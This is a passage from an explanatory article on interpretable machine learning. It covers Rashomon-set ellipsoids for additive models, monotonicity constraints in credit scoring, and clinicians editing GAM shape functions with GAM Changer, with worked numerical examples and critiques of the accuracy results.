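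The second stage, at a tolerance of one percentage point, left 78 models whose coefficients varied considerably. Yet two models drawn at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people on average, and all 78 agreed for nearly 70% of people. The researchers suggest this may be partly because the shared requirements rule out many of the models that would have disagreed.

The researchers propose giving each inmate the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns, rather than choosing one model, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. This policy reached a balanced accuracy of 70.6%. It wrongly flagged 27.8% of the people who did not return to prison, compared with 43.0% for the single scoring system, but it missed 31.1% of those who did return, compared with 17.0%.

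## Imposing monotone or hand-drawn curves on additive models

An analyst can loop over decision trees because there are finitely many of them. The weights of a generalized additive model (GAM) are real numbers, so no program can list all the good models. An expert may also want finer changes than swapping one question for another in a tree, such as flattening a bump in a risk curve. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues therefore describe the Rashomon set as a region instead of a list. To meet an expert's request, a program searches that region for a suitable point.

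### Curves made of steps

With $p$ features, whose shape functions are $f_1$ to $f_p$, a GAM has the form

$$g(E[y]) = w_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p),$$

where $E[y]$ is the expected outcome and $w_0$ is a constant. For a yes/no outcome, $g$ converts a probability into log-odds, so each extra unit on the right multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose the constant is −2, a patient's age contributes 0.5 and their blood pressure 0.3. The sum is −1.2, which corresponds to a risk of 23%. If an expert raised the contribution of blood pressure to 0.8, the risk would be 33%. No curve depends on another feature, so one graph per feature shows the whole model.

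*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes shape functions fitted with smoothing splines, boosted trees and neural networks. Zhong and colleagues use a simpler staircase curve, made by dividing each feature into bins and giving each bin one weight. A monotonicity constraint then only requires each step to be at least as high as the one before it, which is much easier to check than monotonicity in a tree.

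Their objective has three parts:

$$L(w) = \text{logistic loss} + \lambda_2 \sum_{j,k} \pi_{j,k}\, w_{j,k}^2 + \lambda_s \times \text{number of steps}.$$

The logistic loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the actual outcome. In the second term, $\pi_{j,k}$ is the share of cases in bin $k$ of feature $j$, so the term penalizes large weights mainly in bins with many cases. The third term keeps the curves simple, because a step between two neighbouring bins has to improve the fit enough to outweigh its penalty.

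### From a list to an ellipsoid

Suppose the best GAM has a loss of 0.5 and the tolerance is 1%, so the ceiling $\theta$ is 0.505. Changing one weight by a thousandth, or by any smaller amount, leaves the loss well below the ceiling, so the Rashomon set contains infinitely many GAMs.

It does have a convenient shape. For a fixed set of bins, the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, so the good models form a single region without holes or dents. For linear models with squared error and a penalty on squared weights, the region is exactly an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched by different amounts in different directions, as *ElliCE* (2026) notes. With the logistic loss it is only roughly an ellipsoid. At the minimum $w^*$ the slope is zero, so for nearby weights

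$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac12 (w-w^*)^\top H\, (w-w^*),$$

where the matrix $H$, called the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The models with a loss of at most $\theta$ are then approximately those for which

$$(w-c)^\top Q\,(w-c) \le 1, \qquad c = w^*, \quad Q = \frac{H}{2\,(\theta - L(w^*))}.$$

The ellipsoid is wide in directions where the loss rises slowly and narrow where it rises quickly.

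Zhong and colleagues use this only as a starting point. They then adjust the centre $c$ and the matrix $Q$ by gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{Q,\,c}\; \det(Q)^{\frac{1}{2m}} + C \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\max(L(w)-\theta,\,0)\big],$$

where $m$ is the number of weights and the expectation runs over models drawn at random from the ellipsoid. A smaller determinant means a larger ellipsoid, so the first term makes it grow. The second term penalises it for every sampled model whose true loss exceeds the ceiling, and a large $C$ makes such models rare.

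This step took 12 to 17 seconds on their smallest dataset and about seven minutes on the largest, without a graphics processor. The analyst does it once, and every later request is a small optimisation problem that doesn't use the training data. Rudin and colleagues propose this as a way to remove the interaction bottleneck for this model class.

### Two requests in two dimensions

Take two neighbouring bins of one feature, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and hold the rest of the model fixed. If the loss has a curvature of 0.04 in each weight and the tolerance allows an extra loss of 0.005, then $Q = 0.04/(2 \times 0.005) = 4$ in both directions. Let the centre be $(0.5, 0.2)$. The good models satisfy

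$$4(w_1-0.5)^2 + 4(w_2-0.2)^2 \le 1,$$

which is a circle with a radius of 0.5.

At the centre the curve falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and an expert objects that it should never fall. The program looks for the monotone model closest to the centre, measured by the ellipsoid's own formula:

$$\min_w\; (w-c)^\top Q\,(w-c) \quad \text{subject to } w_{j,k} \le w_{j,k+1} \text{ for every } k.$$

If the smallest value is at most 1, the monotone model lies in the ellipsoid and the program accepts it. Here the solution is $(0.35, 0.35)$, which makes the curve flat across the two bins, and its value is $4(0.15^2 + 0.15^2) = 0.18$. Because this ellipsoid comes directly from the curvature, the value is also the share of the tolerance used, so the loss rises by about $0.18 \times 0.005 = 0.0009$. If the centre were $(0.9, 0)$, the nearest monotone model would be $(0.45, 0.45)$ with a value of 1.62, and the program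 would reject it.

An expert can also draw the curve they want. The drawing gives a vector of requested weights $w_{\text{req}}$, and the program finds the closest model inside the ellipsoid:

$$\min_w\; \lVert w - w_{\text{req}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } (w-c)^\top Q\,(w-c) \le 1.$$

Suppose the expert asks for $(-0.5, 0.8)$. The formula gives $4(1.0^2 + 0.6^2) = 5.44$, far outside the set. Because the region is a circle, the closest permitted model lies on the straight line from the centre to the request, 0.5 away from the centre. The whole line is $\sqrt{1.36} \approx 1.17$ long, so the answer is

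$$(0.5,\, 0.2) + \frac{0.5}{1.17}\,(-1.0,\, 0.6) \approx (0.07,\, 0.46).$$

The expert gets a rising curve, but it is less steep than the one they drew. The model is on the boundary, so it uses the entire tolerance.

Replacing a requested curve with the nearest permitted model can lose the property the expert wanted. A flat curve at $(-0.5, -0.5)$ never falls, but the nearest permitted model is about $(0.09, -0.09)$, which does. When Zhong and colleagues requested a rising curve for body mass index (BMI) in their diabetes data, they got one that did not necessarily rise throughout. An analyst can prevent this by adding the inequality $w_1 \le w_2$ to the second problem, which then returns $(0.03, 0.03)$ for the flat curve.

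### How well the ellipsoid matches the real set

Zhong and colleagues tested the approximation on four datasets: COMPAS, the FICO credit data, records of 768 women tested for diabetes, and MIMIC-II, which covers 24,508 patients in intensive care. They measured *precision*, the share of models in the approximate region whose actual loss is below the ceiling. They compared the approximation with a sphere, the starting ellipsoid from the Hessian, and ellipsoids drawn around GAMs trained on 2,000 random resamples of the data. They rescaled all the regions to the same volume and drew 10,000 models from each.

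The optimised ellipsoid had the highest precision on all four datasets. The starting ellipsoid came second and sometimes nearly matched it at larger tolerances. The ellipsoids from resampled data did poorly because the retrained models were too similar to show the shape of the set. Retraining on resamples had also worked poorly for finding good trees.

The ellipsoid can have high precision and still miss good models. At a tolerance of 1%, the researchers had to stretch it in every direction by between 2% (FICO) and 11% (MIMIC-II) before points on its surface fell outside the real set. They conclude that it captures almost the whole set, which is fair in terms of distance but may not be in terms of volume. For a model with 15 weights, stretching every direction by 8.7%, the figure for COMPAS, multiplies the volume by 3.5, so the ellipsoid could be missing most of the good models.

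For an expert's request, the relevant measure is distance. The value in the monotone problem grows with the square of the distance, so a factor of 1.11 in distance becomes a factor of about 1.23 in the value. A request that scores 1.1 or 1.2 may therefore still be within the true tolerance, and the analyst should compute the model's actual loss before rejecting it. To be certain, the analyst can minimise the actual loss under the same inequalities, which takes one round of retraining. With fixed bins this problem is convex, so a solver can find the true minimum. If that minimum exceeds the ceiling, the requirement is infeasible for those bins.

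Zhong and colleagues also say that all models in the ellipsoid predict equally well on new cases. Their figures support this for three datasets at a 1% tolerance. On COMPAS, however, the best model's test accuracy was 69.6%, while models drawn from the ellipsoid averaged 68.3% at a 1% tolerance and 64.9% at 10%.

### Removing a jump in the blood-pressure curve

In the diabetes data, the blood-pressure curve mostly falls but jumps up at a reading of about 60. Zhong and colleagues imagined a user who wants the curve to fall throughout. The program found such a model within the 1% tolerance in 0.04 seconds. It removed the jump mainly by raising the step to its left, and the curves for other features changed only slightly. A similar request for BMI, whose curve drops suddenly at 40, took 0.0004 seconds.

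They then tried two hand-drawn edits. One raised the step on the left of the jump to the height of the step on the right, and the other set both steps to a common height. Both drawings fell outside the ellipsoid. In the first case, the nearest permitted curve still had a small jump at 60. In the second, it kept most of the requested steps but rose slightly between them. Each search took under 0.003 seconds.

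The program could remove the jump when the user asked for a falling curve but not when they drew one, because a monotone request leaves the height of every step open and the program can adjust the rest of the model to compensate. A drawing fixes the heights. In the two-dimensional example, a flat curve at 0.35 is acceptable, but a flat curve at 0.8 has a value of 1.8 and is not. An expert who only cares about the direction of an effect should therefore ask for that direction instead of drawing a curve.

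The request was hypothetical, and a doctor might well object to it because high blood pressure and diabetes often occur together. The program would have accepted it anyway. Acceptance shows that the curve fits the data to within the tolerance, but not that there is a causal reason for the curve.

The ellipsoid can also show whether a model could do without a feature. Zhong and colleagues measure a feature's importance by the average size of its weights across cases, $\sum_k \pi_{j,k} |w_{j,k}|$, and calculate its lowest value in the ellipsoid. For glucose, this minimum was well above that of every other feature. A diabetes model that ignores glucose is therefore infeasible at this tolerance, at least within the ellipsoid.

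### A dip that some good models reverse

The PF ratio measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. In the MIMIC-II model, which predicts death in intensive care, the curve for this ratio has a deep dip at about 330. A doctor might wonder whether patients in that narrow range are really safer.

Zhong and colleagues drew 10,000 models from the ellipsoid and found the downward jump in 7,012 of them. The curve jumped upwards at the same place in some of the other 2,988. Models with nearly the same loss can thus assign these patients either a lower or a higher risk.

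The likely reason is that the bin holds only 0.012% of the cases, or about three patients. Moving a weight by one unit changes the logistic loss of each case in its bin by at most one, so it changes the average loss by at most the bin's share of the cases. If the best loss is 0.3, a tolerance of 1% allows an extra 0.003. Raising this bin's weight by five adds at most $0.00012 \times 5 = 0.0006$, a fifth of the allowance, but can raise a predicted risk from 7.5% to 92%. The same change in a bin with 20% of the cases would add about 140 times the allowance. The ellipsoid is therefore very long in the direction of the sparse bin, and the data barely constrain its weight.

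The 70% is the share of the ellipsoid's volume where the curve goes down, not the probability that the dip is real, and it depends on the tolerance. If the ellipsoid grew around the same centre, the share would move towards one half. A jump that appeared in all 10,000 models would be better evidence of a pattern in the data, but the pattern could still be an error in the records.

The PF-ratio dip may be just such an error. Hospitals don't measure everything for every patient, and analysts often fill the gaps with the average value. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work that traced this dip, and a similar jump for bilirubin, to that practice. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) even uses odd jumps in shape functions to detect harmful imputation automatically. (The two explanations fit together awkwardly, because filling gaps with the average should crowd a bin rather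 than leave it with three patients. Perhaps the sparse bin lies next to the crowded one.)

The researchers required the PF-ratio curve to only fall and the bilirubin curve to only rise, and the program found a model that satisfied both constraints. A hand-drawn edit that removed the dip and left the last step unchanged was also in the set. Another edit, which levelled the curve with the step on the left, fell outside the set, presumably because it moved a step with many more patients. Where the data are this sparse, an expert's knowledge can decide the shape of the curve with almost no loss of accuracy. If the expert is wrong, tests on data from the same hospital are unlikely to catch the mistake.

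### Declaring the constraint before training

Monotonicity constraints are much older than Rashomon sets, and most users impose them during training. In XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, one setting gives the required direction for each feature. While building a tree, the program skips any split that would put the higher prediction on the wrong side. It also bounds the predictions of leaves further down, so that later splits in one branch cannot undo the order. Each tree is then monotone in the constrained features, so their sum is too.

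However, a constrained model can be somewhat worse than the constraint requires, because the program picks each split for its immediate benefit even though a monotone split restricts everything below it. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, call this usual greedy choice far from optimal. On one public dataset, their improved method had up to 1% lower loss than the existing method in the program LightGBM early in training, but only about 0.1% lower loss at the best point.

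Lattice networks impose the constraint on a table of values. For two features scaled from 0 to 1, a small lattice stores a prediction for each of the four corners and interpolates between them. If the values are 0.1 at $(0,0)$, 0.4 at $(1,0)$, 0.3 at $(0,1)$ and 0.7 at $(1,1)$, the prediction in the middle is their average, 0.375. This lattice is monotone in the first feature because $0.4 \ge 0.1$ and $0.7 \ge 0.3$. To keep it monotone, training only has to preserve such inequalities. Unlike a plain GAM, the lattice lets the effect of one feature depend on the other. *DIM* (2025) describes deep lattice networks, which combine such tables with adjustable curves for the individual features. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), companies have used lattice models in production ranking systems.

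Other networks are monotone because every operation in them preserves order. The design in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) computes several weighted sums with non-negative weights, takes the largest sum in each of several branches, passes these through monotone subnetworks and outputs the smallest result. If no input decreases, neither the intermediate results nor the output can decrease. Networks with non-negative weights can still approximate any monotone function, a classical result that *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) cites before applying the idea to parts of a language model.

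Building monotonicity into a model also avoids having to check for it after training, which can be difficult. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that deciding whether an arbitrary trained network is monotone is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. By contrast, checking a GAM made of step functions only requires comparing neighbouring weights.

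### What the constraint costs in credit scoring

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, used three programs to train boosted trees with and without monotonicity constraints on five public credit datasets. He chose the direction of each constraint by economic reasoning (for example, more debt should not reduce the predicted risk), checked it against the training data, and left features unconstrained when the direction was doubtful.

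The table shows his results averaged over the three programs. AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a random defaulter than for a random non-defaulter. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a higher score is worse. Both changes are relative to the unconstrained model.

| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained features | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
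|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The constraints reduced performance very little on the two largest datasets. On the Polish data they made the predicted probabilities much worse, and Koklev suggests that some of the constraints conflict with the real relationships. That dataset has by far the most constraints and fairly few cases, so the comparison can't separate these two possible causes. With only 300 test cases, the German results are too noisy to show an effect in either direction.

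Only the Lending Club models were tested on later data. Koklev trained them on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested them on loans from 2017 and 2018. If the constraints had removed patterns that don't last, the constrained models should have done better on the later loans than the unconstrained ones, but their AUC was the same or 0.1% lower. This is a single dataset with three constraints, but the result doesn't support the idea that monotonicity by itself makes a credit model more robust.

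Lenders have other reasons to want monotone curves. In *Monotone models*, Garve asked the developers of the InterpretML package to add monotonicity constraints, and another participant in the discussion explained that lenders often have to give applicants plain reasons for a refusal. With a U-shaped debt curve, a bank could tell people that their debt is both too high and too low.

### When a second feature undoes the constraint

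In the same discussion, Rich Caruana, one of InterpretML's developers, warned that constraining only some of the features can achieve less than it seems to. Suppose a dataset records each borrower's debt in both euros and dollars, and the unconstrained model lowers the log-odds by 1 between two levels of debt. If the analyst requires that the euro curve never fall, training can leave that curve flat and let the dollar curve fall by 1. Every borrower's prediction stays the same, although the euro curve now meets the analyst's requirement. Real datasets rarely contain perfect copies, but they contain many correlated features, which can have the same effect to a lesser degree.

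The constraint technically holds, because raising the euro amount alone never lowers the predicted risk, but nobody's debt can rise in euros and stay the same in dollars. The ellipsoid method can have the same problem, since its monotone search changes all the weights at once. An expert who has had one curve corrected should also check the curves of related features, which a GAM makes visible, or constrain them together.

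For this reason, the documentation of InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, which fits GAMs with boosted trees, generally recommends correcting a curve after training with *isotonic regression*. This method merges neighbouring steps that are in the wrong order and gives them their average height, weighted by the number of cases. As *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) points out, this is the smallest change that makes the curve monotone, measured by squared differences. If two bins have the same number of cases and heights of 0.5 and 0.2, it returns 0.35 for both, as in the two-dimensional example.

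The other curves don't change, so no correlated feature can compensate. But isotonic regression uses only the one curve and the number of cases in each bin, so the corrected model may no longer be in the Rashomon set. Caruana agreed that constraints during training are better when every feature has to be monotone, and the developers later said the same for cases where a physical law is known.

All this concerns GAMs without interactions, but many fitted GAMs also contain terms for pairs of features. Such a term can reverse the direction of a feature's effect even when the feature's own curve is monotone. InterpretML's guidance is to remove the pairs that involve a feature which must be monotone. *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost* (2023) keeps the pairs by training a constrained XGBoost model and splitting it into curves and pair terms. The feature's total effect is monotone,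 but its own curve might not be, which could confuse an expert who sees only the curve.

### Which route suits which expert

Training under a constraint guarantees the direction of a feature's effect for every possible input, and it works for model classes too complex to describe with an ellipsoid. It doesn't guarantee accuracy, so to measure how much accuracy is lost, an analyst has to train a second model without the constraint, as Koklev did. On most of his datasets, he tried 625 combinations of settings with three training runs each, or 1,875 runs before training the final version of one constrained model. An analyst can manage with fewer runs, but the interaction bottleneck remains.

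This is not much of a burden for a bank that has used the same list of directions for years, but it doesn't suit an expert who only discovers what they want by looking at curves. Such an expert might ask for a falling blood-pressure curve, notice that the BMI curve now looks strange, correct that, and then change their mind about the first request. Each step takes a fraction of a second with the ellipsoid, and the expert learns at once whether the request fits within the tolerance. GAM Changer is just as quick but doesn't return an edited model to the Rashomon set.

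The speed depends on a fixed set of bins. If the model has a cut point at a blood pressure of 60 and the doctor knows that the risk changes at 65, no point in the ellipsoid represents the curve the doctor wants, and the analyst has to fit a new ellipsoid. Merging existing bins is easier. It forces their weights to be equal, which restricts the ellipsoid to a flat slice that is also an ellipsoid with a known formula. In the two-dimensional example, the slice where $w_1 = w_2$ runs from $(0.03, 0.03)$ to $(0.67, 0.67)$. Zhong and colleagues computed such slices in under a thousandth of a second, compared with five minutes or more for fitting a new ellipsoid.

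The shortcut works best for small changes. With 10% of the bins merged on FICO and COMPAS, the slices were about the same size as newly fitted ellipsoids. With 30% merged, the new ellipsoids were 20% to 29% larger per dimension than the slices. On MIMIC-II, all 10,000 tested ways of merging 30% of the bins gave an empty slice, so the shortcut found no good models with those bins.

The number of possible bin sets is also very large. A model with ten features and 40 bins has 30 internal boundaries, and there are about 5.9 million ways to remove eight of them. Each resulting bin set has its own ellipsoid containing infinitely many models. Zhong and colleagues suggest an interactive display for exploring them but did not build one, and they invented all the requests in their experiments.

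## Editing a model directly and checking the cost

Doctors have edited real medical models with GAM Changer, a tool for redrawing shape functions by hand. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe the tool, two models they edited with it, and a small user study. Wang also led the work on TimberTrek. Since an edit can take a model out of the Rashomon set, its effect on accuracy matters as well as the reason for it.

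### Redrawing part of a curve

The user loads a trained GAM and a sample of cases into a web browser or notebook, and sees one shape function at a time, drawn as a staircase with one step per bin. They draw a box around the steps they want to change and pick a tool:

- Move drags the selected steps up or down.
- Interpolate replaces them with a straight ramp from the first step to the last.
- Align gives them all the height of the leftmost step, the rightmost step, or their average.
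- Delete sets them to zero, so the feature has no effect there.
- The monotonicity tool makes them rise or fall throughout, using isotonic regression.

If the original steps have heights $f_k$ and hold $n_k$ cases each, isotonic regression chooses the new heights $g_k$ that solve

$$\min_{g}\; \sum_k n_k\,(g_k - f_k)^2 \quad \text{subject to } g_1 \le g_2 \le \dots \le g_K.$$

Suppose four bins have heights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.35 and hold 400, 100, 200 and 300 cases. The second bin is higher than the third, so the algorithm merges them and sets both to their weighted average, $(100 \times 0.6 + 200 \times 0.3)/300 = 0.4$. This is higher than the fourth bin, so the algorithm merges all three and sets them to $(300 \times 0.4 + 300 \times 0.35)/600 = 0.375$. The final heights are 0.2, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.375.

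The weighted sum of squared changes is about 6.4. The interpolation tool would produce a ramp of 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35, which also rises throughout, but the sum would be 12.25 because the ramp lowers the second step so much. Isotonic regression also keeps the average score of the 1,000 cases at 0.305, while the ramp lowers it to 0.27. The isotonic regression tool changes only the selected region, so a user can make a U-shaped curve fall on the left and rise on the right.

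### Safeguards against bad edits

After each edit, GAM Changer recalculates accuracy, balanced accuracy, AUC and the counts of each type of error. Users can see these figures for all cases, the cases in the selected region, or a subgroup such as women.

The software also warns about correlated features. When a user selects a region, it compares the affected cases with the whole dataset on every other feature and ranks those features by the size of the difference. Someone who edits the predicted risk for very old patients would see that most of them are women.

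Users can undo any edit or return to an earlier version. The history stores each edit with a time and a comment, and users must confirm every edit before saving the model.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that none of this stops a user from overfitting the model, adding a harmful bias or manipulating predictions on purpose. The figures also depend on which cases the user loads. For both medical models, the team loaded 5,000 random training cases. The original model was fitted to those cases, so the comparison probably makes an edit look somewhat worse than it would on new patients.

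### Editing a sepsis model

A physician on the research team trained a GAM to predict which children should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data cover 26,564 pediatric patients at a large hospital. Seven features record age and vital signs, and another 83 record whether a keyword such as "fever" or "pain" appears in the description of the child's complaint. The model had an AUC of 0.865 on the 20% of the data used for testing.

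The physician made the edits during a video call with three other researchers. The model measures breathing rate and blood pressure as differences from the normal value for the child's age.

| Feature | Odd pattern | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Risk peaks near 96°F (35.6°C) | Interpolate from 95 to 96.5°F | Nothing in physiology makes 96°F more dangerous than 95°F |
| Temperature | Risk dips from 103 to 104°F (39.4 to 40°C) | Align | The dip may reflect delayed treatment and make sick children look healthier |
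| Temperature | Small dips from 104 to 105.5°F | Make rising | The dips do not fit physiology, and a child in one of them might not get care |
| Breathing rate | Risk falls below −21 breaths a minute | Flatten | No physiological explanation |
| Breathing rate | Risk fluctuates at high rates | Make rising from 7 to 40 | Above the normal rate, faster breathing should only raise the risk |
| Systolic blood pressure | Risk falls below −15 | Align with the step on the right | A false alarm is safer than a missed case |
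| Systolic blood pressure | Risk fluctuates from about 60 to 80 | Interpolate | No physiological explanation |

The dip at 103°F may occur because doctors give a child medicine to lower the temperature and wait to see whether it works. If sepsis treatment then begins after the period the model covers, the child appears in the records as untreated. The physician feared that doctors would learn from the model to see such children as healthier than they are.

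For fast breathing, the team also considered a straight ramp. The physician preferred isotonic regression because a ramp would have removed the original curve's plateau between 8 and 28 extra breaths a minute. That range is typical of children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who rarely need treatment for sepsis.

Some of the edits reflect a preference for false positives over false negatives, as well as medical knowledge. Blood pressure readings far below normal are often faulty, and only 19 of the 5,000 loaded patients had a reading below −20, but the physician still wanted the model to give these patients a high risk. For the same reason, the physician kept a sudden rise in risk above 95, although those readings are probably errors too. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, because false positives do more harm there than false negatives.

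The paper reports no AUC for the edited sepsis model, so how the edits affected its performance is unknown. The researchers planned to adapt the model for a large hospital and monitor it there over time, but no results from that study seem to have appeared. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* (2025) states that predictive models had not yet improved the early diagnosis of sepsis in children.

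### Editing a pneumonia model

The second model predicts which pneumonia patients will die. It uses 46 features of 14,199 patients and had a test AUC of 0.853. A machine learning researcher made the edits after discussing them with a physician and two others on the team.

The curve for age mostly rises, from −0.4 for patients in their twenties to 0.5 for those in their nineties. But after 100 it drops sharply, to about the risk of someone 30 years younger. The drop could be due to a few outliers, or people who live that long may be unusually resilient. The physicians did not want to deny care to very old patients on such weak evidence, so the team raised the curve after 100 to the level of the step just before it. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 loaded patients. The edited model wrongly predicted death for two more of them, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004.

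The curve also jumps between ages 86 and 87, raising the predicted probability of death by 4.89%. Patients just below the jump might miss care they need, so the team replaced the curve between ages 81 and 87 with a ramp. They also deleted the effect of asthma, which had lowered the predicted risk.

An earlier description of the tool, *GAM Changer* by Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021), presents the same edits and figures as a hypothetical scenario. It calls the loss of accuracy negligible, because almost any change to an optimised model makes it fit the training data worse, and adds that the edits will probably help the model generalise. The first point is sound, but the second is a guess, since nobody tested the edited model on later patients or at another hospital.

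In both cases the physicians belonged to the research team, and nobody measured whether the edits changed patient outcomes. The examples show that doctors can use the tool to express detailed medical views, but not that the edited models are safer.

### What seven data scientists did with it

Wang and colleagues also tested the tool with seven data scientists recruited through the InterpretML package's online forum. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media, and all had built GAMs for work. After an eight-minute tutorial, each spent the rest of an hour-long session working with a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan. The suggested tasks included making the curve for credit scores monotone, smoothing a drop for loans between $2,000 and $4,000, and deleting the effect of unverified income.

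The seven participants rated the tool 6.14 out of 7 on average for ease of use, and all gave it full marks for enjoyment. But they were volunteers who already used GAMs, and the study did not compare the tool with another method or measure whether the edits improved the model.

The interviews are more informative. All seven participants had seen implausible curves at work, and most already had ways of removing them. Two had to remove them because a US rule requires lenders to explain refusals. At one participant's company, a legal compliance team inspected each model and decided which features it could use. Another participant trained many models with different settings and kept those that were accurate and showed the expected trends, which amounts to searching the Rashomon set by hand. One automatically smoothed the curves of every new model and said this had improved accuracy in use.

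Participants disagreed about one of the suggested edits, so the resulting model would have depended on who edited it. The loan model predicted that people with almost no debt were somewhat less likely to repay than people with a little more. Five participants found this plausible, since someone without debt may have no experience with loans. Two of the five still raised the score for people with almost no debt, one to make the curve monotone and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. A third kept the trend and only smoothed small bumps in the curve, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first.

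### How much an edit can raise the loss

GAM Changer doesn't show the loss, so an analyst has to calculate it separately to find out whether an edited model is still in the Rashomon set. There is a simple estimate of how much an edit can cost. Suppose training has fitted a curve so well that, in every bin, the average predicted probability equals the share of positive cases. If an expert then shifts the height of bin $k$ by $\Delta_k$, and the bin holds a share $s_k$ of the cases, the logistic loss on the training data rises by at most

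$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_k s_k\,\Delta_k^2.$$

This follows because the second derivative of the logistic loss is never more than 1/4. Isotonic regression minimises the same weighted sum of squares, so it has the lowest bound of all the ways to make a curve monotone. For the four bins above, its bound is about 0.0008, compared with 0.0015 for the ramp. If the best loss is 0.3 and the tolerance is 1%, the loss can rise by 0.003, so both edits stay in the set.

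The edit for patients over 100 also has very little effect on the model's performance. The 28 patients are 0.56% of the sample, and the shift can't be much larger than 0.9, the height of the whole curve, so the bound is about 0.0006.

Edits to different curves can add up. If two edits each raise the score of the same patients by 0.5, those patients move by 1.0, and the bound is four times that of a single edit. An analyst should therefore compute the loss after all the edits together. (Real training methods use penalties or stop early, so the bound is only approximate for most GAMs.)

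If the edited model is outside the set, replacing it with the nearest permitted model may undo part of a correction the expert had good reason to make. Before deciding whether to replace it, the expert and the analyst need to know why the edited model fits the data less well.

### When lower accuracy counts against the edit

Editing a model of the 2011 Christchurch earthquake noticeably reduced its accuracy. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) trained a GAM with pair terms on 7,291 sites to predict where the ground would spread sideways. The model predicted lower risk at sites with the strongest shaking and at sites where the groundwater was less than 0.7 metres deep, although engineers expect both conditions to raise the risk.

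The researchers replaced the curves for shaking and groundwater with smooth monotone ones and the curve for distance to the river with a single step. They also overwrote parts of three pair terms. Test accuracy fell from 80% to 75% and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. On the test sites, the edits corrected 56 wrong predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong.

Hsiao and colleagues attribute the odd patterns to sparse data and missing information about soil. Sparse data can explain only a small part of the lost accuracy. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and 35 combined fairly shallow groundwater with very strong shaking, which together make up at most about 1% of the training sites. Most of the lost accuracy must come from parts of the curves with more data, where the original patterns predicted well.

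Soil is a better explanation. Perhaps the strongest shaking in Christchurch hit firmer ground. Shaking would then still cause spreading, as the engineers believe, even though the most strongly shaken sites there spread less, as the original model predicted. The edited model's lower accuracy is therefore a reason not to use it in Christchurch. It might do better in a city where strong shaking hits soft soil, but the researchers did not test this. Adding soil data would probably help more than choosing either version of the curves.

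Lower accuracy is weaker evidence against an edit if past treatment affected the outcomes. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have a condition that would kill 20% of them without treatment. The staff always treat it at once, and 8% die. A model trained on the records predicts 8%, and a doctor who wants to use the model to decide whom to treat raises this to 20%. On the records, the edit increases the loss by 0.055 for each of these patients, or 0.0055 overall. If the best loss is 0.3, that exceeds a tolerance of 1% of the best loss. But if the hospital stopped treating these patients because of the model's low prediction, 20% would die, and the edited model's loss would be lower by 0.071 per patient. Testing on the hospital's records would therefore favour the wrong model for this decision. However, the doctor can't confirm the 20% from those records and needs other evidence, such as outcomes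 for patients who went untreated.

The sepsis model has a similar problem, because it predicts whether a child received treatment. If doctors delayed treatment for some children with a temperature of 103°F, a test on the same records would count a correct warning about them as a false alarm. So a lower AUC after that edit would not prove the physician wrong. The hospital could learn more by checking how many of these children later needed sepsis treatment.

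Sometimes the labels describe something other than what the expert wants to predict. In *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025) wanted to find overshooting tops, the parts of a storm cloud that rise above its flat top and often accompany severe weather. They had labels only for convection, the rising air that produces such storms. They trained a GAM on these labels and then edited it to detect the tops, for instance by flattening a spike in the brightness curve that came from small, low clouds. Convection covers a much larger area than the tops, so a model that marked only the tops would score badly against the labels.

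Even so, Mitchell and colleagues found that performance got worse when they adjusted the curves too finely. They recommend making the first round of edits with the training data before checking the validation data. They also recommend never making a major change because of one image.

### Testing an edit on later data

The fairest test of an edit uses data from the conditions the expert had in mind. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) came close to this in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*. They trained a GAM on 15,589 intensive care stays at a German hospital to predict which patients would return or die within three days, and kept the most recent data for the final test. Two senior physicians and the model's developer then inspected all 85 curves and pair terms in four hours and removed 18.

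Five of the 18 concerned a blood-clotting test. The team noticed that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019, so the curves from earlier years no longer applied. The model would have scored better on random test cases from those years by keeping the curves, but recent cases could reveal the problem.

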